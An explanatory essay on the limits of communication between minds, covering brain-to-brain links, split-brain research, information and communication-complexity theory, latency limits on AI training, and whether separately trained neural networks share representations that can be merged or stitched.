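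If the story is accurate, something about the taste crossed from one brain to the other. But the story doesn't include a data rate, and Tatiana would need only a few bits to know that an unpleasant taste was present. It also doesn't show whether the twins shared a single experience or each had her own copy. The twins have been connected since before birth, so they are more like two hemispheres than two adults with new implants. They show that people can share sensations and remain distinct, since each twin is aware of the other as someone else.

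Artificial links have carried far less. In 2013 Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues connected the brains of pairs of rats. A light showed one rat which of two levers to press, while electrodes recorded activity in its motor cortex. A computer turned the recording into electrical pulses in the second rat's motor cortex. The second rat couldn't see the light, but it chose the correct lever about 64 per cent of the time. For two equally likely levers, that accuracy amounts to less than 0.06 bits per choice. The second rat had already learned which pulses went with which lever, so it received a cue in the researchers' code rather than the first rat's knowledge of the task.

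A year later Carles Grau and colleagues sent the greetings "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France. The sender imagined moving their hands for a one and their feet for a zero, and electrodes on the scalp picked up the difference. The receivers then got magnetic pulses to the head, which made them see a flash of light for a one and nothing for a zero. The link carried about two bits a minute, about 300 times slower than a fast typist, and the receivers still had to decode the flashes into letters.

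Both experiments bypassed the usual senses without providing a wider channel, so they provide little evidence about whether Churchland's link would work. Sotala and Valpola thought merging two minds would probably need at least millions of connections. In 2012 they counted a 96-electrode implant among the most advanced devices and described the remaining problem as "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques". That seems too optimistic, because both brains would also have to learn to use the link.

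### One mind or two?

A wide enough link between two brains might leave no separate people to communicate. Sotala and Valpola compare joining two brains to reversing a split-brain operation. If cutting the corpus callosum turns one mind into two, connecting two brains thoroughly should produce a single mind with access to what both people knew.

Researchers disagree about whether the operation creates two minds. Split-brain patients say they feel unchanged and seem to behave normally in company. De Haan and colleagues consider that a patient might be two conscious agents who coordinate well, or one whose experiences no longer fit together, like a film with the sound out of sync. There may also be two agents who share some experiences, and a few philosophers have suggested that the number of agents is between one and two. De Haan and colleagues propose a test in which the patient freely chooses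 one of four options by imagining the thing that stands for it, while a scanner reads both hemispheres. Unrelated choices in the two hemispheres would be strong evidence against a single mind.

Integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness, uses a quantity called phi to measure how integrated the information in a system is. According to the theory, a conscious agent exists wherever phi reaches a local maximum. Two parts that exchange very little information should therefore be two agents, because each has a higher phi than the whole. When the parts are strongly interconnected, the whole has the higher phi and there is only one agent. On this account, the boundary of a mind is where the flow of information drops.

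If this is right, limited communication is part of what makes agents separate. It would then be partly true by definition that communication limits every group of separate agents, because agents without the limit would have merged. But that wouldn't explain why people communicate as slowly as they do. The boundary between two agents depends on how the flow of information between them compares with the flow inside each, so they could share a very fast link and stay separate if their internal connections were much stronger still. Bits per second are also a poor measure of integration. Two people on a video call exchange millions of bits per second without becoming any less distinct, because so little of that data directly affects either person's thinking.

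Other theories place the boundary of a mind elsewhere. According to recurrent processing theory, a mind can be unified even when its information isn't. When healthy people track moving objects on both sides of their view, each hemisphere appears to follow only the objects on the opposite side, yet the person seems to experience one scene. If so, a drop in the flow of information need not be the boundary of a mind, and a split-brain patient could still be one person.

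The philosopher Roland Puccetti held almost the reverse, that everyone has two minds even before surgery. In *The case for mental duality*, first printed in 1981, Puccetti (2010) argues that the corpus callosum duplicates experience instead of unifying it. In his account, each hemisphere receives half of the visual scene directly and the other half from its neighbour, so each has its own experience of the whole scene, and neither experience spans both hemispheres. He says the silent hemisphere never complains because it never produced speech, and would have known this before the operation.

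Puccetti's evidence comes from patients who have lost the outer half of what each eye sees. When the cause is damage where the optic nerves cross, doctors find the loss only by testing each eye separately. Puccetti explains that the corpus callosum still copies each half of the scene to the other hemisphere. After surgeons cut the corpus callosum and the other links between the hemispheres, the loss shows even with both eyes open. This is good evidence that visual information crosses between the hemispheres, but much weaker evidence for two minds, because someone who thinks the corpus callosum unifies experience would also expect cutting it to cause a loss.

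If Puccetti is right, a link of 200 million bits per second can join two minds without merging them, so limited bandwidth can't be what keeps people's minds separate. Churchland's view is closer to this one. He expected linked people to understand each other roughly as one hemisphere "understands" the other, but he still described them as different individuals.

Joining two brains might also produce three minds. Philosophers use *hive mind* for a group in which both the members and the whole have minds, and the whole has some of its experiences through its members. Octopuses are a speculative candidate because they have a central brain and a smaller one for each arm that can act with some independence. Linked AI systems might be another, if AI systems ever become conscious. On some versions of integrated information theory, overlapping systems can't all be conscious at the same time, so hive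 minds are impossible. Two people connected closely enough to share an experience would instead immediately become one mind.

Whether a link passes on knowledge depends more on what each brain could do after it was disconnected. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist linked to a physicist. Some connections between their subjects would be visible only to someone who understood both, so neither person would know what to ask the other. A merged mind might notice those connections quickly. In the terms used earlier, the merger would give each person access to the other's knowledge without guaranteeing uptake, because after separating they would keep only what they had learned while joined.

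### What the count changes

In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo asks how connected minds might upset individualistic ideas about what people owe one another. Much of the answer depends on whether we count experiences or the people who have them. Suppose two friends share the feeling in one hand and nothing else, and someone hits that hand with a hammer. There is only one pain, but counting it once seems unfair, because it could mean giving scarce painkillers to two unconnected people in moderate pain before the two friends in severe pain.

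Counting people gives odd results when they overlap almost completely. A person could lose any one cell and still be conscious, so some philosophers argue that a body contains a huge number of overlapping conscious subjects, each with slightly different cells. A large person would then contain more subjects than a small one, yet hitting the large person's hand is surely no worse than hitting the small person's.

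One way to reconcile these judgements is to count experiences, but recognise that most of what makes a pain bad is its effect on the rest of someone's mind. The two friends share a sensation, but each has their own fear and their own spoiled plans, so the blow is about twice as bad as it would be for one person. The subjects within a single body share nearly everything, so counting them separately adds little. The Hogan twins fit this account too, since the same taste of ketchup seems to be part of a pleasant experience for Krista and an unpleasant one for Tatiana. The account depends on pleasantness being a feature of a person's whole experience, and neuroscientists might find that it isn't.

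Cases where people merge only temporarily are harder. If doctors could fuse two patients' minds during a painful operation, leaving one stream of pain instead of two, it is unclear whether this would halve the suffering or only make both patients feel the same pain. Sotala and Valpola raise similar problems about responsibility, asking whether forcing two people to merge would be murder and who would be bound by a contract that a merged mind signed before splitting.

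## Which limits on communication bind any physical system?

Churchland's link between brains would still be a physical channel, and engineers could calculate its maximum rate as they do for a telephone line. Information theory and physics set several such limits on brains, computers and anything else that sends signals. Some concern how fast bits can travel, and others concern how many bits a task needs, which matters because a slow link is adequate when there is very little to send.

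### What noise does to a channel

Shannon showed in the 1940s that a noisy channel can still be almost free of errors, provided the sender goes slowly enough. If the noise is steady and random, the maximum reliable rate is:

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

In the formula C = W log₂(1 + S/N), C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. If a telephone line has a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, its capacity is 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits per second. A suitable code can make errors as rare as the users want at any rate below the capacity, but no code can do so above it.

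Doubling the signal's power would add only about 3,000 bits per second to this line. Widening the range of frequencies helps more at first, but it also lets in more noise, so the capacity eventually levels off for a given signal power. This ceiling implies a minimum energy for each bit received, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules when the noise comes from heat at room temperature.

At Zheng and Meister's typical human rate of 10 bits per second, that comes to 3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, several hundred billion billion times as much. Most of that power does other work, but the gap is so large that heat noise can't be why people communicate slowly.

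### Why lost information stays lost

Suppose a pharmacist receives a smudged prescription. The doctor could have written any of 32 equally likely drug names, so the name carried 5 bits. The smudge leaves four candidates, so only 3 bits got through. The pharmacist can retype the prescription neatly or have an AI program sharpen a photograph of it, but the result will contain at most 3 bits about what the doctor wrote, and any further detail will be a guess. Phoning the doctor would help, because the doctor is a separate source.

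This is an example of the *data-processing inequality*. If X is what the sender knows, Y is the message, and Z is whatever the receiver works out from the message alone, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I(X; Y) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The rule applies at every step of a chain, so a story that passes through an interpreter, a journalist and an editor can't reach the reader with more information about the event than the interpreter passed on. But the steps don't have to lose any information, and computers routinely make perfect copies.

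The inequality also doesn't account for the effort a message saves. The rules of chess and the position on the board determine the best move, so a player with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from hearing it, but a real player might save hours. Similarly, someone who had a model's training data and the exact training program could, at least in principle, repeat the training and get the same weights. The file of weights would give them almost no new information in Shannon's sense, but it would spare them an enormous calculation. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, according to *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026). Much of the value of communication is that the receiver doesn't have to repeat the sender's work, and mutual information doesn't measure that.

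### Messages for someone who already knows a lot

A message can be shorter if the receiver already knows something related. Suppose two birdwatchers, Ann and Ben, visit the same wood and each note whether they saw a robin, a wren and an owl. Ann's list is equally likely to be any of eight, so sending it would normally take 3 bits. But their lists never differ by more than one bird, so Ben's own list leaves only four possibilities for Ann's, and he needs just 2 bits from her. The uncertainty that remains about Ann's list, X, given Ben's list, Y, is called the *conditional entropy*, H(X|Y).

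If Ann has seen Ben's list, she can use the 2 bits to say which bird they disagree about, if any. More surprisingly, 2 bits are also enough if she hasn't seen it. Writing 1 for a bird seen and 0 for a bird missed, she and Ben agree beforehand to sort the eight lists into four pairs of opposites:

- 000 and 111
- 001 and 110
- 010 and 101
- 011 and 100

Ann has 101, so she tells Ben that her list is in the third pair. Ben has 100. The list 010 differs from his in two places and 101 differs in one, so hers must be 101. The method always works, because the lists in a pair differ in all three places and so can't both differ from Ben's in at most one place.

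David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved a general version in 1973. For long messages, the sender needs to send only about H(X|Y) bits per item, even without seeing what the receiver has. The sender must still know how its knowledge and the receiver's tend to be related, as a lecturer may know what second-year students have usually learned without knowing what each one remembers. The receiver may also have to compute a lot to find the one message that fits.

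Like Weaver's example of sending the Bible with one bit, this is some evidence that communication need not burden every intelligent system, because agents that already have a lot in common may need only short messages. But Ann and Ben also agreed in advance on what each digit meant, and minds that learned separately may not have done that.

### Questions that take a long conversation

Often two people need only the answer to a question about both their lists, not the other person's whole list. In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao began studying how many bits they must exchange to get that answer, which researchers call the *communication complexity* of the question. In the standard version, Alice and Bob each hold a string of n bits and have unlimited computing power. Alice can always send her whole string, so researchers try to find out when fewer bits are enough.

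If Alice and Bob each hold an n-bit string and must determine with certainty whether the strings are identical, they need to exchange about n bits. With fewer, there would be more possible strings than possible conversations, so for some pair of different strings, x and x′, the conversation when both hold x would be the same as when both hold x′. If Alice held x and Bob held x′, they would exchange those same messages and wrongly conclude that their strings matched.

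Allowing a small chance of error greatly reduces the communication needed. Alice treats her string as a large number, divides it by a randomly chosen prime, and sends Bob the prime and the remainder. Bob divides his number by the same prime. The remainders always match if the strings are identical, but if the strings differ, they match only when the prime divides the difference between the two numbers, which has fewer than n distinct prime factors. Choosing from the first 1,000n primes therefore keeps the chance of error below one in a thousand. The message length grows only with the logarithm of n. For the 12.5 trillion bits of Kimi K3, the prime and the remainder take at most 59 bits each, so two machines could check that they hold the same model by exchanging about 120 bits.

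Other questions have no such shortcut. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of the hours they are free, out of n, and want to know whether they have one in common. In the worst case they must exchange on the order of n bits, even if they accept a small chance of error. Checking hours at random helps little, because they may share only one free hour and nothing else in their lists indicates which it is. Real diaries are easier because people can start with likely times, such as the weekend.

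Sharing knowledge can involve a similar search. In Sotala and Valpola's example, the economist and the physicist don't know which of their ideas are connected, and finding out could mean going through most of what each of them knows. This is only an analogy, because connected ideas are rarely as simple as matching entries on two lists. But it suggests that agents of any kind would need a long time for some exchanges if they knew a lot and had no idea where to look.

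How much Alice and Bob must communicate also depends on how precise an answer they need. They can estimate the proportion of places where two strings differ by comparing 10,000 random positions, and they will usually be right to within a percentage point, however long the strings are. But to find the number of differences to within about √n, where n is the length of each string, they would need to exchange on the order of n bits.

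### Agreement without pooling the evidence

Two people may only want to agree on how likely something is. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start with the same probabilities, then even if they see different evidence, their current estimates must be equal once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proved that reaching that point doesn't require an absurdly long conversation, although he had expected that it would.

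In Aaronson's basic procedure, Alice announces her estimate, Bob updates his and announces it, and they continue in turn. They come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For a gap of no more than 0.25 with a probability of at least 0.75, that is:

1/(0.25 × 0.25²) = 64 messages

The formula doesn't depend on how much evidence they hold, so two people with a lifetime of study need no more messages than two who have each read one article.

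In the proof, Aaronson tracks the square of each person's estimate, averaged over everything that might be true. This average rises as the two learn from each other, and every message sent while they still disagree raises it by more than δε². It can never exceed 1, because no estimate is above 1, so the disagreement must end within 1/(δε²) messages.

An exact estimate could take many bits to write down, so Aaronson also gives a version with two bits per message. Alice reports only whether her estimate is well above, well below or close to what an eavesdropper would expect. The proof shows that this version needs at most 3,072 times as many messages. In the example, that is about 400,000 bits, which would take 11 hours to send at 10 bits per second. Aaronson made no attempt to reduce the multiplier, so the number of messages actually needed could be far smaller.

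Agreeing is much easier than finding the right answer, though. Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Both put the chance at 50 per cent, so they agree before either speaks, although one bit from Alice would tell Bob the answer. If each has n bits of evidence, getting close to the truth on a randomly chosen question about that evidence takes on the order of n bits of communication. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the accuracy of the agreed estimate among the questions Aaronson's result leaves open.

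The result also assumes that both people are honest, started with the same probabilities, and can work out how the other would react to any evidence. Aaronson illustrates how unusual such people would be. Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 per cent. If the assumptions hold, she should expect his estimate to rise, on average, to 90 per cent. The calculations in Aaronson's version are also impractical, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives efficient procedures that don't require shared starting probabilities.

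Aaronson concludes that the unrealistic assumption is that people start with the same probabilities, and that they start with different ones partly because they are different people. If he is right, more bandwidth would not settle most lasting arguments. Two copies of an AI model come closer to meeting the assumption because they begin with the same weights, although they may not update rationally.

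### Distance, energy and wiring

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of optical fibre. A signal therefore needs about 24 milliseconds to cross the 4,800-kilometre network described in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A nerve signal takes about as long to cross a human brain from one side to the other, so a computer system the size of a continent could have communication delays similar to a brain's.

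Delay limits how often agents can reply to each other, but not how much they can send at once. A conversation of 1,000 short messages, each waiting for the one before, would spend 24 seconds in transit on that network. Between Earth and Mars, if each message took ten minutes to arrive, the same conversation would take about a week, however much data the link could carry.

Moving information also takes energy. Communication accounts for 80 per cent of the human cortex's energy use, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, doubles its energy use but makes the signals only about 40 per cent faster.

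Axons can't get much thinner either. They carry signals using tiny valves that heat can open at random, and an axon needs enough valves for these random openings to average out. An axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide has too few. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six accidental signals a second, and shrinking them slightly more would raise that above 100. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who led this work, doubts that brains have a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

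All this makes a good case that brains are close to the limit for neurons, which isn't the limit for all matter. Engineers can use metal and glass instead, but an electrical signal still has to charge the wire it travels along, and a longer wire takes more energy to charge. The energy needed for a calculation itself doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

The number of links needed to connect every member of a group to every other also grows quickly. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 members need 45 links, 1,000 need 499,500, and a million need about 500 billion. Reading the messages takes additional time. Brains avoid this by grouping neurons with similar jobs into dense clusters and keeping long connections rare. A cow's brain has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, and its neurons can't grow fast enough to stay as well connected.

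Many tasks don't need a link between every pair. Suppose four chips each hold a number and all of them need the total. Each could send its number to the other three, which takes 12 messages. Or they could pass a running total down the line and then send the result back, which takes six. For N chips, the second method takes 2(N − 1) messages, or about two per chip. It works because the total is about the same size as each number that went into it. If every chip needed all the other numbers separately, each would have to receive N − 1 of them. How much communication a large group needs therefore depends on whether its members' contributions can be added together.

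### Where AI training meets these limits

Training a large AI model is already subject to most of these limits. Thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text and calculate a gradient, then combine their gradients and update the weights before starting the next batch. Developers also split each layer's arithmetic across many chips, which have to exchange results before the next layer can begin.

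Even a single chip can spend much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision multiply-and-add operations a second, while its main memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes a second. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates that the chip has to use every byte about 300 times to stay busy. Multiplying two square grids of numbers allows that much reuse only if the grids are at least about 900 numbers wide. Spreading the work over more chips gives each one a smaller piece, so it reuses each number less and waits more.

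Researchers measure training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. For a three-month run on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that efficiency drops noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹, the run could not finish in three months on any number of chips. Epoch AI calls this second limit the latency wall, and a few steps of arithmetic show where it comes from:

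1. The simplified model has 100 layers. Each needs two multiplications of large grids on the way forward and two on the way back, so one update takes 400 in sequence.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including network delay, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
3. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. By a common rule for efficient training, a model should have one weight for every 20 tokens, which gives 4.3 × 10¹⁴ weights.
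5. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 2.2 × 10³¹ in total.

Adding chips would not raise the limit, because each step has to wait for the one before, but larger batches would, since they reduce the number of updates. The limit rises with the square of the batch size, so a wrong guess about how large batches can usefully get changes the estimate a lot. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat their estimates as accurate only to within a factor of 10 or 100.

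In 2024 they expected training runs to reach the lower limit in about three years. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about a twentieth of that limit. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest runs would reach the limit in just under two more years. But AI can also improve without such growth. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a two-hundredth of the lower limit, although a commenter points out that the largest models may have used more.

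Epoch AI's plan for the 4,800-kilometre network is more optimistic than the 2024 estimate. Under the plan, 23 data centres would train one model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens, 275 times as many as in the 2024 estimate, and would take 4.8 seconds to process. The model would have 72 trillion weights. Sending a full gradient at 16 bits per weight over links of 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second would take about 0.19 seconds, and the delay in the fibre would bring the total to about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips stopped computing during that time, training would slow down by less than 5 per cent.

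Those links would each have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole network at $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. NVIDIA has trained a model with 340 billion weights across two sites, hiding much of the traffic by sending gradients in pieces while the chips kept working. (Other training methods synchronise much less often.)

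The plan doesn't quite overturn the 2024 limits. It assumes that engineers have solved communication inside each data centre, and each site would do only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on average. The batch size is also extrapolated from smaller experiments. DeepSeek v3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used at most 63 million tokens per batch. Still, the two analyses together suggest that long distances are a fairly minor problem, and that the harder limits come from moving data within and between nearby chips. Chip production shows a similar strain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shortages of fast memory and of the packaging that joins it to the processor, rather than of processors themselves, held back AI chips in 2025.

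Cost may limit computation before physics does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### How far the limits are from ten bits per second

None of these results predicts a rate anywhere near the human one. Communication complexity sets the number of bits a task needs, which is the same for people and machines, but how long the task takes depends on the link:

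| Task | Bits needed | At 10 bits/s | At 100 billion bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that two copies of Kimi K3 match, with a small chance of error | about 120 | 12 seconds | about a nanosecond |
| Nearly agree on a probability, as in Aaronson's two-bit version | at most 400,000 | 11 hours | 4 microseconds |
| Find out whether two sets drawn from a billion items overlap | up to 1 billion | 3 years | 0.01 seconds |
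| Send Kimi K3 in full | 12.5 trillion | 40,000 years | 2 minutes |

The last column leaves out delay, which matters most for agreement. The 400,000 bits go back and forth in about 200,000 messages, so over 4,800 kilometres of fibre the conversation would take up to 80 minutes, and adding bandwidth would hardly shorten it.

Signal delay and the energy each bit requires are the best support for an intrinsic limit, because no design can remove them. They don't explain why people communicate so slowly. The results on communication complexity support a weaker claim, that some tasks get harder for any agents as the amount they have to compare grows. Even over a link 10 billion times faster than human speech, the comparison would take three years again if the sets were also 10 billion times larger.

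Whether communication stays a tight limit for machines depends on how fast their links improve relative to the rest of the hardware. Between Nvidia's V100 and H100 servers, arithmetic speed and network bandwidth both rose about eightfold, while memory bandwidth rose less than fourfold, so to stay fully busy the H100 has to do about twice as much arithmetic as the V100 with each number it fetches from memory.

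## Do minds that learned separately share a code?

A fast link is of little use if the receiver can't understand what arrives. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this problem would hold AI systems back. Their blog posts, collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), were mainly about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind.

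### Thoughts in different languages

Yudkowsky thought AI systems would rarely trade *cognitive content*, meaning what a system has learned from its data. For example, programmers could get databases of old chess games, but not what another chess program had learned from them. It was usually easier to repeat the learning from the raw examples.

He expected this to be difficult even for two systems running the same code. If each sees an apple for the first time, forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". Different designs would make it harder. He allowed for exceptions, such as systems that programmers had deliberately built to share, and he doubted that translation would stop a superintelligence. Two systems could start, he wrote, by looking at the same apple at the same time to identify a concept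 they both had, then build a common language from there.

Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in many different designs and then converge on one that later seems obvious. Commercial developers try hard to match standards, and people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements. He expected sharing to get easier as AI designs converged.

Both thought this mattered for how AI growth would spread. If an AI's improvements are useful only to itself, they compound within that AI, which could get far ahead before anyone else benefits. If developers can trade improvements widely, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly without any one project gaining much of a lead. Yudkowsky added that people couldn't use the improvements in either case, because a biological brain can't install an algorithm written for a computer.

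A 2023 review of the debate's predictions scored this one clearly for Hanson. By then most leading systems were neural networks, and most of those used the *transformer*, the layered design behind today's language models. Developers routinely reused one network's internal representations in another system, and they could combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. Commenters objected that averaging works only for models that share a starting point and early training, which rules out most pairs of large language models. One also pointed out that developers still trained nearly every new language model from scratch. Another suggested that this was instead because the models had all been trained on much the same text, so each had learned little that the others lacked.

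Hanson was right that designs would converge. But two versions of one image generator are a poor test of the apple argument, because both got most of their concepts from the same parent model. A better test would use models that started from different random weights and learned separately.

### Why averaging two good networks can ruin both

A very small network with one input, two *hidden units* and one output shows what goes wrong. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network multiplies each value passed on by another weight and adds the two products to get the output.

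Network A has weights of 1 and −1 into its hidden units, and 1 and 1 out of them. Given 3, its first unit passes on 3 and its second passes on 0, so the output is 3. Given −3, the units swap roles and the output is again 3. The network has "learned" to drop the minus sign. Network B does the same job with its hidden units in the other order:

| Network | Weights in | Weights out | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
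|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The plain average outputs zero whatever the input, although both parents were perfect.

This is an example of *permutation symmetry*. If W₁ holds the weights into a layer of hidden units, W₂ holds the weights out of it, and P is any reordering of the units, then a network with weights PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ behaves exactly like the original, because Pᵀ undoes P. The random starting weights and the random order of the training data determine which unit ends up with which job. Two units have only two possible orders, but *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of possible orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units at about 10³⁴⁹⁸, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable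 universe.

Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order is intractable in general for networks with more than two layers, but their approximate method doesn't try every order and usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. It goes through the layers one at a time, reordering one network's units so that their weights resemble the other's as closely as possible.

They gradually blended one model's weights into the other's and measured the *loss barrier*, which is how far the loss (the model's error) at the worst point rose above the average loss of the two originals. After matching, the barrier was zero for networks that read handwritten digits and for sufficiently wide networks that classify small photographs. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, matching cut the barrier by 67 per cent but didn't remove it. Matching also failed on narrow networks, either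 because no good order exists or because the method couldn't find it.

One of their experiments comes close to the trade Yudkowsky had in mind. They divided a collection of pictures in 100 categories between two networks, so that each saw 80 per cent of the examples from one half of the categories and 20 per cent from the other. The merged network had a lower loss on the whole collection than either parent, though not a higher accuracy, so some of what each had learned survived the merger. A network trained on all the pictures did better still, so merging was a poor substitute for pooling the data.

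Merging more than two networks is harder. The original method matches each network to the average of the others, and *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network. The paper proposes merging networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one is left, so eight networks take three rounds. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends weight matching to models that use only some of their sub-networks for each input.

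### Language models that meet halfway

Transformers have more ways to differ than the order of their units. For example, a transformer can write all its hidden states in a rotated system of coordinates, as if every map in an office had been redrawn with east at the top, and still behave identically if all its layers adjust. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tried to undo these differences in separately trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models:

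| Alignment before blending | Loss barrier, 160 million weights | Loss barrier, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Matching by comparing weights | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Earlier method that learns an alignment for one model | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learning an alignment for both models | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Comparing weights had worked well on small image networks but was almost useless here, even after Li and Shen extended the method to cover rotations. Running text through the blended model and repeatedly adjusting the alignment to reduce the model's errors did work. Adjusting both models, instead of fitting one to the other, helped further.

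If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 4.60 means that at the worst point the blended model typically assigns the right next token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models do, so it doesn't work as a language model. With a barrier of 0.23, the blended model assigns about four-fifths of the original probability and still works.

The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another open model of about the same size, and Li and Shen don't know exactly why. The method requires both models to have compatible designs, dimensions and token vocabularies. Even a small barrier means that the blend is slightly worse than the original models on average, so these results show that the models can be made compatible, but not that either gained knowledge from the other.

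Yudkowsky was largely right about the problem with weights. Two copies of the same program that learn separately end up with incompatible weights, and by 2026 aligning them still took a fair amount of computation and sometimes failed. But the copies could still share a code somewhere other than in their weights.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

Researchers can also compare what networks compute from the same input. In *model stitching*, they connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained conversion. If the hybrid works well, the first network's representation must have contained the features the second one needed. The conversion has to be simple, or it might compute those features itself.

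Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, review several successes. In 2015 Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi found that they could stitch a network trained on photographs of objects to one trained on photographs of places without losing much performance, although early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Later researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear conversion and got good answers to questions about pictures. (Others have trained links between different language models.)

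Why would something so simple work? Suppose model A represents each food by two numbers, and model B has learned the same relationships but with the whole arrangement turned by 90 degrees:

| Food | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Tomato | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Carrot | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

If B sends its numbers for "apple" directly, A decodes them as "carrot". But each pair of foods is as similar in B's code as in A's. Multiplying the lists for apple and tomato number by number and adding the results gives 0.8 in both models. The same calculation gives 0.6 for tomato and carrot, and 0 for apple and carrot. Once the two codes for apple and tomato are matched, a quarter-turn is the only rotation or reflection that fits, and it also translates carrot correctly without a matched example of carrot.

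Luca Moschella and colleagues used these similarities as the code itself. They described each item by its similarity to a fixed set of shared examples. This let them connect an encoder trained in one language, such as English, to a decoder trained in another, such as French, without training a conversion between them. Their method is fairly close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that two systems could start from an apple they had both seen.

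By a rough estimate, converting between the codes of larger models could take few examples and little transmission time. A linear conversion between two codes of 4,096 numbers each has about 17 million entries. If one code were an exact linear function of the other, 4,096 suitably varied examples that both models had processed would be enough to calculate those entries. At 16 bits per entry, a link carrying 100 billion bits per second could then send them in about 3 milliseconds. Real codes don't match exactly, so the conversion takes more examples and leaves some error.

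### Are the codes becoming more alike?

Huh and colleagues go beyond the claim that codes are translatable and propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this model the platonic representation, after Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of ideal forms. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" both come from the same world, so a good enough model of either should end up representing that world. They also argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have less room to differ.

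One test of whether separately trained models represent things alike used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, a vision model picked out the most similar pictures, and a language model picked out the captions most similar to its caption. The score was the fraction of the selected pictures whose captions were also selected. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores with vision models. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones also resembled each other more.

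Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this test was too easy. The original set had only 1,024 pictures, so two models might pick the same neighbour just because there was nothing closer. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours was 0.135, or just over one in ten. When they searched 15 million pictures, it fell to 0.008, or fewer than one in a hundred. That is still far above chance, but far from a shared code. With more choice, the vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while the language model might match its caption to one that named the same make.

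Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours stayed at one per cent of the collection as it grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that agreement increases as language models get better, but that this trend flattens out for recent models.

Part of this disagreement may be unavoidable. The caption "a red car" doesn't record the car's pose, and more training on captions can't recover it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that touch can convey shape but not colour. Pictures and captions are therefore a hard case, and two language models trained on similar text should agree more closely.

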